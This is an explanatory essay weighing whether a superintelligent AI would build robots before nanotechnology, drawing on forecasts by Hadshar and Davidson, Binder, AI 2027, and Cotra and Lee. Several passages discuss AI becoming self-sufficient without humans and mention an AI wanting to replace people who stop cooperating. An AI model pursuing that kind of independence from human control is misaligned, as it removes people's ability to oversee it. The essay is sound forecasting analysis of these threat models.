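# Would a superintelligent AI need humanoid robots before it could build nanotechnology?

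## The argument and its terms

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all thinking. People who forecast how one would change the physical world often predict that it would eventually build nanotechnology, meaning designed machines of molecular size that can build a wide range of products, including copies of themselves. Some think the AI must first build a large workforce of robots. Others think it could take the direct route, developing nanotechnology with existing laboratories and workers instead of building the robots first.

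*The Industrial Explosion*, a June 2025 post by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson on the discussion forum LessWrong, sets out a version of the first view. They start from an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability grows rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. They then ask how an industrial explosion would follow, in which physical production grows rapidly because automated factories and robots build more of themselves. In their account, AI systems begin by directing human workers. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots, and finally the machines shrink until they work at the scale of molecules. The middle stage is a robot phase, in which human-scale machines, humanoid or not, do most physical work before nanotechnology exists.

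A commenter under the post asked: "why expect much of an intermediate 'big robots' phase?" The reasoning that followed took only a few sentences. As numbered premises it runs:

1. A superintelligence already exists.
2. For it, nanotechnology may be easier to develop than capable humanoid robots, and quicker to iterate on.
3. It would refrain from building nanotechnology only if it judged nanotechnology too dangerous or impossible.
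4. In either case it would never build nanotechnology at all.

The conclusion is that a robot phase never leads to nanotechnology. If the AI can build molecular machines and is willing to, it does so at once, without a robot phase first. If it can't or won't, it never builds them, even if robots become widespread.

As worded, the argument has a gap. The commenter wrote only that nanotechnology "might turn out to be in many ways easier" than humanoids, which is too weak to support the "never" in the conclusion. Premise 3 also leaves out the most ordinary reason for delaying a project, which is that another is quicker to do first. Suppose nanotechnology is possible and safe but would take ten years with today's laboratories, while good robots would take two and would speed up the rest. A superintelligence would then have a reason to build robots first. So the argument needs the stronger claim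 that nanotechnology *is* the easier project, and premise 4 needs the further assumption that no later instrument or discovery would change the AI's verdict.

Most of the evidence that nanotechnology is easier than robots concerns only the robots. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that Carnegie Mellon University had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while robotics had only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. He thought that reasoning is, in an absolute sense, much easier than perceiving and acting. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, written when Google DeepMind's Genie 2 was a current model, attributes the difficulty to data. Researchers had taught robots very simple tasks from synthetic examples, but realistic practice environments for harder tasks were difficult to make, and large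 models of the physical world looked more likely to help with planning and coarse movement than with fine motor control.

This fits the commenter's picture of an AI whose intelligence far exceeds its ability to act physically, but it doesn't show that nanotechnology is any easier. Building molecular machines also requires acting in the physical world, on parts too small to see or pick up. And a superintelligence could apply its design skill to robots too. Another participant in the thread thought that industrial robots may look hard only because humans are bad at designing them, and that even a little superintelligence would help a lot in making workable ones out of old commercial machinery. Inference Magazine similarly argues that automated researchers could ease the shortage of data by designing better training algorithms. Premise 2 is a claim about which of the two problems shrinks more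 as the designer gets smarter, and the commenter gave no estimate for either.

Humanoids are only one kind of robot. Hadshar and Davidson expected many of the first general-purpose robots to be humanoid, because most physical equipment is designed for human bodies, but they expected more specialised shapes to dominate later. An AI that can hire from a population of billions already has plenty of human bodies to work with, so it may have more use for robot arms, vehicles and automated benches that do tasks people do slowly or badly. We could easily conclude that the AI doesn't need humanoids without settling whether it needs robots of some other kind.

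### What counts as nanotechnology

The word covers several technologies, and the case for the direct route is much stronger for some of them than for others.

Redesigned living cells are the closest to existing practice. A bacterium is a collection of molecular machines that copies itself, in some species within hours, and biologists can rewrite its DNA to make it produce substances it never made before. A cell is far larger than a molecule, so it stretches the definition, but Davidson agreed in the thread that the category should include small-scale biotechnology. He was responding to a discussion in which one commenter had gone further, proposing that an AI could breed engineered creatures the size of fruit flies, which double their mass every few days, and then merge them by a kind of metamorphosis into animal-sized workers. Another participant called this a bit silly for any AI short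 of a superintelligence, because only a superintelligence could understand biology well enough to do it. Davidson doubted that metamorphosis could work this way.

New machines made of protein or DNA use the same materials as living things, but without a cell around them. Researchers can already fold DNA into chosen shapes and design proteins that no organism makes. They have not used these parts to make a general builder, a machine that takes instructions and produces a wide range of other machines.

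Another kind of nanotechnology, and the one many readers of this literature picture first, is stiff machines made of diamond-like material. Eric Drexler worked out the theory in a 1991 thesis and the 1992 book *Nanosystems*. His molecular assembler depends on mechanosynthesis, which builds structures by moving reactive molecules to chosen positions instead of letting them meet at random in solution. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical review of the idea, calls the thesis an impressive first theoretical pass, given the computers of the time, but reports that the wider scientific community has been extremely sceptical of the actual assembler designs. The reviewer thinks some of the criticism was unfair, including the accusations of pseudoscience. But forces behave very differently at the nanoscale, which creates engineering problems that no manufacturer has faced and that may prove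 insurmountable.

A superintelligence might therefore judge the diamond-like assembler impossible and still see a clear path to engineered bacteria. The "impossible" in premise 3 would then rule out only one branch of nanotechnology. Whether engineered bacteria without assemblers would count as nanotechnology depends on the definition, and people on both sides of the dispute have tended to define the term loosely.

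### What it would mean to need robots

"Need" is just as ambiguous. Someone who says an AI needs robots before it can build nanotechnology may mean that robots are physically required, that they are the quickest way to do so, or that they merely happen to come first.

An AI that has to manage without people is a case of physical requirement. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss such a system in the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra calls it self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that controls enough machines to maintain and expand itself if no humans were left. She thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never happen. With nobody to pour a reagent or replace a pump, such an AI needs machines that can handle objects before it can make anything, including nanotechnology. The same AI would not need those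 machines if it had a few hundred cooperative technicians.

Even if robots are not required, building them first can be faster when there is enough laboratory work to do. Suppose the AI has human technicians, but they would need eight years to run the ten million experiments required. If the AI could build robotic laboratories in two years and run the experiments in one more, it would save five years. If the physics were the same but a thousand experiments were enough, and people could do them in three months, the two years spent on robots would be wasted.

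Humanoid robots may also come first for purely commercial reasons. Companies could sell them in large numbers to warehouses and car plants well before any superintelligence exists. One commenter on the post considered this a real possibility and pointed to cars and drones, which are already in wide use and lack only an AI good enough to control them. If a superintelligence then had human chemists make its first molecular machines, the robots would have come first but played no part in making those machines. Nanotechnology might even come before capable humanoid robots. *More on the AI takeover*, an older Foresight Institute essay, describes a period in which computers replace office workers while manual workers remain cheaper than a capable humanoid body, and predicts that nanotechnology will end that period by making such bodies cheap to build.

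A forecaster who expects robots to arrive before nanotechnology and a critic who calls them unnecessary can thus both be right. The commenter denies that a robot phase *leads to* nanotechnology. That claim would be wrong if robots made nanotechnology arrive five years sooner, but not if they merely came first.

### What Davidson conceded

Replying to other people in the exchange about biological robots, Davidson granted "some chance" that the world skips the robot phase and goes straight to nanotechnology or advanced small-scale biotechnology, and said that the three stages were never meant to exclude skipping one. When estimating how fast robots could multiply, Hadshar and Davidson had already written in the post that growth could be even faster if AI quickly developed advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first.

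Davidson's more important reply was to a participant who had pressed him on how strong an AI he was assuming. He answered that the post assumes abundant AI labour at the level of top humans and nothing stronger, which is a different starting point from premise 1.

A large supply of AI workers at the level of top humans would be like an enormous staff of excellent chemists, physicists and engineers. Each would still need roughly as many experiments as an excellent human does, and adding more workers would not make a chemical reaction run faster. A superintelligence would learn more from each experiment. Davidson guessed in the thread that it might learn ten times as much per experiment and per robot built. A commenter who suspected a much wider gap compared it to building a rope bridge, which modern engineers with physics and precise measurements can get right the first time, while ancient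 builders would have needed about a thousand failed attempts. The boundary between the two kinds of AI is blurry, since a billion top-level minds running a hundred times faster than people would far outpace humanity on any problem that can be solved by thought alone. But for work that depends on laboratory experiments, the number of experiments needed may determine whether the existing laboratories are enough.

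Much of the disagreement went away once Davidson stated his assumption. He was describing a scenario in which superintelligence does not exist yet, so the commenter's objection, which assumes that it does, doesn't apply.

But some forecasters assume a superintelligence and expect robots anyway. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, reports his view that a superintelligence will at some point be held back by its inability to affect the physical world directly. He expects it to pour resources into robotics at that point and create a robot economy within months. The objection applies fully to him. Davidson has kept the sequence. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast, he and MacAskill discuss a phase of AI-directed human labour, then "autonomous replicators", then atomically precise manufacturing.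 The new label for the middle phase doesn't specify what the machines look like, so it is easier to defend but claims less about robots.

Davidson's assumption is also hard to maintain for as long as his stages would last. Hadshar and Davidson expect the intelligence explosion to begin before the industrial one and to move faster. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder estimates that a self-replicating economy would have a doubling time (how long a population of machines takes to build as many again) of roughly a year. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and begins to transform the physical world. During a takeoff, AI that only matches top humans when the first robot factory opens could be well past them after a doubling or two. Premise 1 would then become true partway through the robot phase, and the objection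 would become the weaker claim that superintelligence cuts that phase short.

One participant asked where a superintelligence that strong would have come from. If it had to take over the mass production of chips to become that strong, the industrial explosion would already have happened by the time premise 1 came true. Another participant expected software improvements alone to produce a strong superintelligence on existing hardware, with little need for a larger industry first. The commenter's argument fits well only with the second account. In the first, much construction has already happened, and whether robots did it depends on how much of the work people were still doing.

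*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) suggests a way to make progress without settling what a superintelligence could do. It starts with a billion AIs that are each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If these AIs would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. The direct route might then be open even on Davidson's assumption, as long as the expert-level AIs didn't need a robot workforce. Even if they would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, and the remaining question would be what the extra intelligence adds.

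Denain and Ho could think of only one public example of detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about future AI, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in weeks. They quote Cotra's prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would likely have technologies such as molecular nanotechnology a year or two after it starts, and complain that forecasters have thought hard about how good the AIs will be but very little about how hard the technologies are. The same complaint applies to premise 2, which ranks two engineering projects by difficulty without estimating how hard either is.

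## Why many forecasts put robots first

Several forecasters have estimated how fast robots could multiply once AI can control them well. They start from machines that people already know how to build, which is the main attraction of putting robots first. A robot arm can help assemble another robot arm without any new discoveries in chemistry, whereas a general-purpose molecular-sized builder would need discoveries that might take decades or never come.

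Hadshar and Davidson begin with human workers because AI could direct them without any new hardware. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI would watch and advise them in real time and plan the work of whole factories. The best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, so coaching might double output. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might triple it. Output could double again if office workers who had lost their jobs to AI moved into manual work. Together, these gains would multiply output by about 12, which Hadshar and Davidson round to 10.

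Readers of the post argued that this figure could be too low or too high. One pointed out that the estimate for individual workers assumes a normal distribution of productivity, and that the gain could be much larger if a few workers are many times better than the rest. Another doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because many office workers would rather live on a lower income than take a factory job. Whatever the right number is, it is a one-time gain, because there are only so many people and each can only work so well.

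Robots remove that limit because factories can make more of them. In the second stage, factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the factories reproduce as a group without any single robot having to copy itself. Once these factories can't build large objects any faster, designers turn to smaller ones, which are quicker to build. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than animals, partly because they have more surface area per unit of mass through which to take in material. The move to smaller objects leads to nanotechnology, the third stage.

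Hadshar and Davidson suggest that some technologies may not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure to run experiments. If nanotechnology is one of those technologies, it makes sense for robots to come first. This is a better reason than the advantage of small machines, which would make an AI want nanotechnology from the day it became superintelligent and so doesn't explain why robots should come first.

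### How long the first doubling would take

Hadshar and Davidson estimate the first robot doubling in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it.

One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. A factory that cost $1 billion and produces $1 billion of new equipment a year could pay for a copy of itself in a year. US manufacturing produced about $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of physical capital it used, which implies a doubling time of about two years. The calculation ignores human labour, which accounts for roughly half the cost of production, but Hadshar and Davidson think running the factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also expect very capable AI managers to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which would bring it to a year or less.

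The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer can use existing factories and spread their cost over perhaps ten years. If the robots had to build all their own factories and double in number within a year, the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would add more costs. With these corrections, the doubling time becomes one to two years, though cheap AI engineers might reduce it to about one. Hadshar and Davidson put less weight on this method.

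In the main text they conclude that the first doubling would take "on the order of a year", but their appendix, after going through the same estimates, ends with "a few years". Their evidence includes solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each at times doubled every two years or so, and the world's stock of robots, which most recently took six years to double. The two conclusions are close enough for a rough research note, but the difference matters because the length of every later doubling depends on the first.

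### How fast the doublings would get shorter

Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. A learning curve measures this as the number of times production must double before the cost halves. Hadshar and Davidson found no trustworthy figure for robots. The investment firm ARK Invest gives one doubling but doesn't publish its raw data. The figure is about 3 for the economy as a whole, 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, and anywhere from 1 to 10 for chemicals. Computer chips are an exception, at 0.2. If robots cost half as much to make, the same resources can make twice as many, so their growth rate doubles. Hadshar and Davidson expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times.

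The following illustration shows how much depends on that range. Suppose the first doubling takes one year, and the doubling time halves after every *n* doublings. The first *n* doublings take *n* years, the next *n* take half as long, and so on, so the total is

*n* × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*n* years.

In reality the process would stop at some physical limit, but nearly all of the time would have passed by the time robots were doubling every week.

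| Doublings before the doubling time halves (*n*) | Time for the whole acceleration | Growth in the number of robots by the time they double in about six days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | about 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | about a billion-fold |

If the first doubling took three years instead of one, the total would be between 6 and 30 years. In the slower cases, most of the wait comes early, when there are still few robots. With *n* = 5 and a first doubling of one year, the number of robots would grow only 32-fold in the first five years. Someone could develop nanotechnology by another route during this long early period.

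A participant in the discussion objected that these learning curves come from human companies, and that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings because it learns more from each robot. Davidson thought it would get a single large jump and then improve at the same pace per doubling as humans do. With the tenfold advantage he had guessed at, 10 billion robots would give it the doubling time that humans would reach with 100 billion. In the illustration, a tenfold gain equals a little over three doublings. Skipping those would save nearly all of the two years if *n* is 1, but only about a third of the ten years if *n* is 5.

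The participant asked whether the same would hold for a group of ten-year-olds running a robot company. On Davidson's view, they would only have to build ten times as many robots as Tesla to make them as well and as cheaply. Davidson replied that the children would more likely stop improving at some point, and that humans might also stop at a point where a superintelligence would not. But he saw no reason why a superintelligence's advantage per robot should start at 10 and keep growing past 1,000. The participant cited the rope bridge, which modern engineers can get right the first time. Eventually Davidson allowed that a superintelligence might learn better ways of developing technology, as humans did with the scientific method, and gain an advantage of 10,000 to one.

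Neither had the data to settle the matter. If the participant is right, the robot phase would be much shorter than the learning curves suggest. But an AI that learns that much from each robot would presumably also learn more from each chemistry experiment, so the argument gives no reason to expect robots before nanotechnology.

### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* is a useful test because its AI is already superintelligent when the building boom starts. By mid-2028 the AI, Agent-5, is far beyond top human experts in every field. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI directs displaced workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. *AI 2027* estimates that such an economy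 would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could trade with the human economy.

An appendix compares the process to car factories switching to planes and tanks in the Second World War, except that superintelligent managers make the switch about five times as fast. The estimated doubling time is based partly on Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which makes about 750,000 vehicles a year. Those vehicles weigh 1.5 million tons, while the factory probably weighs well under a million. A factory can therefore produce its own weight in less than a year.

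This comparison makes copying a factory look easier than it is. Tesla buys its steel, glass and chips from other companies, and its factory makes cars, not the presses and machine tools that a second factory would need. A fair estimate has to also include the mines, smelters and toolmakers.

### Binder's count of the whole supply chain

Binder does this in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Binder adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, and then works out how fast the whole system could grow if all its output went back into production. If *x* is the list of what every industry produces in a year, the condition is

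*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *Ax* is the goods industries use up to make other goods, *Dx* is the replacement of worn-out equipment, *B* is the equipment needed per dollar of yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate. Binder solves for the highest *g* and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a single industry has machines worth $100 that produce $120 of goods a year. The industry uses up $50 of those goods as inputs and spends another $10 replacing worn-out machines. The remaining $60 becomes new machines, so the stock of machines grows at a rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months.

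Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same. He puts the cost of a robot body at $30,000. The table below shows his growth rates converted into doubling times. Each row adds another cost to those in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Factories staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|
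| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Time to build and install equipment | 14 months | 9 months |
| Part of output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

At this price, robots add little to the delay, most of which comes from everything else the economy has to build. A robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. That seems inconsistent with his earlier table, where the same rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time in the first column from 11 months to 18.

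Other changes could raise or lower the estimated doubling time. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets the automated economy choose better-suited production methods and gets four to eight months. According to Part 4, energy is the tightest constraint with current technology, and giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years. One reader of the series had expected advanced chip factories to be the main bottleneck, but thought they probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth.

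Annual doubling applies to an economy already organised for making machines. Machinery is about 1% of US output today and would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. If AI that could do people's work at a competitive cost arrived now, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, which is closer to Hadshar and Davidson's "few years" than to their "year". Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

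The three estimates agree partly because they were not developed independently. Binder helped suggest the factory-capital method to Hadshar and Davidson, and Davidson commented on Binder's series. Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite an earlier report from Forethought, where Davidson works, and say they basically agree with it. Binder's tables improve on the simpler calculations, but the agreement on about a year is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent.

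All three also assume that the robots work. The forum user who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is. Binder also deliberately leaves out superintelligence and new technology. He expects this simplification to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and their inventions would transform production again. In his account, nanotechnology could well arrive while the robot economy is still growing.

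### What it would take to do without people

The growth estimates show what robots could do for an AI. The question of whether it needs them is clearest for the self-sufficient AI that Cotra and Lee discuss, which would have to keep its power plants running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch new chips, all without human help. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

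Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands of humanoids, and she suspects that poor control limits them more than their bodies do. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and no robot hand is nearly as good as a human one. He worries even more about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

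Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch. When he wrote about them six years before the interview, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough. He suspects the reasons are maintenance and thin profit margins. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

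Thin margins would matter much less if robots could replace most manual labour, because demand would be enormous. The objection about repairs is stronger, because Binder's six-week payback assumes a robot that works almost every hour of the year. If an elbow motor fails every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it may never pay for itself.

Lee also doubts that the AI would know enough. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and the textbooks behind. It might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on those workers' tasks by then, because automating them is so profitable. If they haven't, a very capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and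 improve by trial and error.

Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems currently takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine a later stage with millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who do the odd jobs that the robots can't. Lee thinks a few thousand people is far too few, because the odd jobs are spread all over the world. A mine in Chile still needs someone on site even if a robot can do 99% of the work there, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable.

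Replacing people may therefore require robots even if nanotechnology research doesn't. People already staff laboratories and supply their chemicals, instruments and electricity. A superintelligence could depend on the labour of tens of millions of people while it developed nanotechnology, and it would need no new robots as long as those people kept going to work. Lee himself thinks an AI could run a whole society through willing people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do. The AI would need robots first only if it wanted to get rid of the people, or if they stopped cooperating, before nanotechnology was ready.

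Nanotechnology might also replace people directly, letting an AI become self-sufficient without building a large robot workforce. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing humans and robots in laboratory research until the research produces small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She finds it hard to give this path a very low probability. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it could require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

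### Humanoid robots in 2026

An AI that wanted humanoid workers today would find few useful ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. At that pace they would make about 64,000 in 2026, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, which started from a tiny base. Most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

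Humanoid robots are getting cheap. Unitree, a Chinese company, charges about $13,500 for its child-sized G1, and Binder cites reports that Tesla hopes to sell the full-size Optimus for $20,000. But a robot's work can still be expensive if it is slow or often breaks down.

RobDemonstrations of what robots do well are also misleading. China-US Focus' *The Robot Revolution is Upon Us* (2026) describes Unitree's machines vaulting, kicking and sparring on stage at China's Spring Festival Gala. Those routines were choreographed, and handling unfamiliar objects is much harder. Inference Magazine collected figures that show how far robot hands lag behind human ones. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and the Shadow hand, sold as the most advanced five-fingered one, only 4 kg. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors. One robot hand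 was advertised as having 17 touch sensors, and one of Unitree's had 94.

The shortage of training data makes this worse. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls it a significant bottleneck for reliable large-scale automation, because recordings of touch, precise motion and contact with objects are slow and expensive to collect.

A superintelligence might overcome the data problem. A reader of Inference Magazine pointed out that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and a superintelligence should do at least as well. Binder makes a similar argument from history. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch, and robot hands are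 already better than that.

But better control doesn't make a motor stronger or a joint last longer. Electric motors are heavy for the force they produce and work poorly at small sizes. ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding alternatives such as artificial muscles and touch-sensitive skins. An AI could suggest designs for these, but Inference Magazine argues that simulation is an imperfect substitute for seeing how a material holds up after a month of heavy use. Robotics research has to wait for experiments, as nanotechnology research does.

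Then someone has to manufacture the robots. Denain and Rivière find that the scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

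In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches a million a month, which exceeds even the higher range and comes two years earlier. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the scenario counts robots of every kind and has a superintelligence in charge, whereas Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that build robots. Still, judging by their numbers, a superintelligence that built humanoids first would probably have to wait years for a large workforce, unless it could greatly speed up factory construction and parts supply.

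### Robots of other shapes

Most robots look nothing like people. In 2025, according to Denain and Rivière, manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. A superintelligence could also design robots in shapes that nobody makes yet.

One critic of *AI 2027* thought it gave humanoid robots far too large a role, given how many human workers an AI could already direct. A co-author agreed that he should have emphasized humanoids less, but still expected them to matter because they can switch between many tasks and look after themselves. He thought that if the AI could mass-produce only a few designs at first, it should choose the most flexible one and add others later.

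Another reader explained why the robots' shape matters little for growth. A population of 500 humanoids working in machine shops and factories can sustain itself if it can build more than 500 new ones, along with the factory and its machines, before any of the original robots wear out. But perhaps 200 crab-like robots for heavy work and 200 octopus-like ones for delicate work could do the same job more cheaply.

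The growth estimates don't depend on humanoids either. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes humanoids because a sufficiently capable one could obviously replace a human worker, which makes the cost easy to estimate. He considers this assumption conservative. To automate deliveries, for example, a company would do better to build self-driving vans than humanoid drivers.

Lee has a better reason to care about the human shape. He says that in most factories today, it is cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to buy a humanoid that can do both jobs. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job this way and keep hiring people for the rest. If robotics advances rapidly but companies still make few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would be satisfied with any kind of automation that took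 over more of the work.

People could also adapt the workplace instead of improving the robot. Factory work demands skilled hands because engineers designed it for people, and Binder expects future machines to have tools mounted directly on their arms, so they won't need to grip them. Lee partly concedes this, since he thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with bad hands could still do most tasks, although people might have to redesign the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

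## What kinds of nanotechnology are possible, and how fast they could multiply

An AI that could build molecular machines might avoid the years of work on gears, factories and repairs that a large robot workforce would require. Premise 3 allows that nanotechnology may be impossible, but this depends on the kind. Engineered cells are clearly possible, and some new machines made of protein or DNA very probably are. Whether the diamond-like machines that Drexler described are possible is an open question.

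### What living cells already do

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with algae, which are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that copy themselves. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and one recent strain doubles in just over two. Each cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read instructions copied from DNA and join amino acids into a chain in the specified order. The chain folds into a protein, which may be a motor, a pump or a tool for making other molecules.

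A ribosome is therefore a programmable builder, although it makes only proteins. Cells get other materials indirectly, through proteins that help turn calcium and phosphorus into bone or make lignin, which stiffens wood. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a clever enough designer could use ribosomes to make tools, then use those to make better tools from stronger materials. They think some genome could almost certainly produce a tiny arm that places individual atoms. Nobody has designed one, so this is a guess about what a much better designer would find.

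They expect such a designer to find a lot, because evolution is a poor way to design things. It involves no planning, and each change has to be useful by itself before it can spread. In giraffes, the nerve that controls the larynx runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, a trip of about fifteen feet. The route was short in fish, and no single mutation could straighten it as necks got longer. If a new organ needed five genes that each occurred in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 would have all five. An engineer can change many parts at once and can build an arm that is useless until it is finished.

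The machinery that evolved in cells is also made mostly of a weak material, protein. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. This weakness makes proteins easy to evolve, since a small change often leaves a protein that still works, but it limits how strong or stiff the machinery can be. Engineers don't have to use materials that evolve easily. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, and that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

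But aircraft don't build other aircraft. People make them in factories full of specialised machines, while a bird grows from an egg. These examples show that engineers can beat evolution at one task when they don't also need the product to reproduce. A self-copying machine has to carry its own factory or live inside one. A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's post noted that because a microbe carries its own, all its parts have to work under the same conditions. It can't smelt metal, because the heat would destroy its proteins and DNA.

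*Grey goo is unlikely*, a critique of microscopic replicators, similarly argues that nothing can maintain a large temperature difference over a very small distance. A microscopic builder therefore couldn't melt material, as most 3D printers do, and would have to rely on chemistry that works at the temperature of its surroundings. It might also run out of ingredients, as algae and bacteria often run out of iron.

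These limits restrict what small builders can make and where they can grow, but they don't make engineered cells impossible. Algae already grow under the same limits, so a superintelligence could hardly conclude that such cells can't be built. It could still conclude that they would be too limited to be worth the trouble.

### What Drexler calculated

Drexler's *Nanosystems* analyzes what molecular machines could do if someone could build them from stiff, strongly bonded materials. Yudkowsky and Soares compare mechanosynthesis to placing Lego bricks one at a time, whereas a ribosome joins small, preassembled sets of bricks.

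The machines in the book are small even compared with biological ones. One gear assembly has about 3,500 atoms, while haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has about 10,000, and a ribosome has more than 100,000. Drexler chose designs that he could analyse with the methods of 1992, even where better ones probably existed. The computers he designed would work by sliding diamond rods past each other, because the behaviour of rods was easier to calculate than that of electronics at that scale.

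Robert Freitas used the same approach in 1998 to design an artificial red blood cell. It would be a diamond or sapphire-like pressure tank a thousandth of a millimetre across, and by his calculations it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural red cells of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work, but they use it to show how far biology may be from the physical limit.

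Such calculations can show that a finished machine would work under the known laws of physics. An AI that wanted nanotechnology quickly would also need a way to assemble the first machine, and the calculations give much less guidance on that.

Drexler also moved away from the free-living replicators that made his early work famous. According to Open Philanthropy, he thinks the evidence is stronger for atomically precise manufacturing, in which a factory assembles large objects from very small parts, than for molecular nanotechnology more broadly. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Freitas started with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, proposed such a factory, which might fit on a desk. It would run on natural gas, propane or acetylene, and need electricity and a cooling system. It could build another nanofactory, but only where someone kept it supplied.

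### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought molecular assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, which the Foresight Institute quotes, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He reasoned that a machine would have to hold all the atoms taking part in a reaction to control it. Its fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

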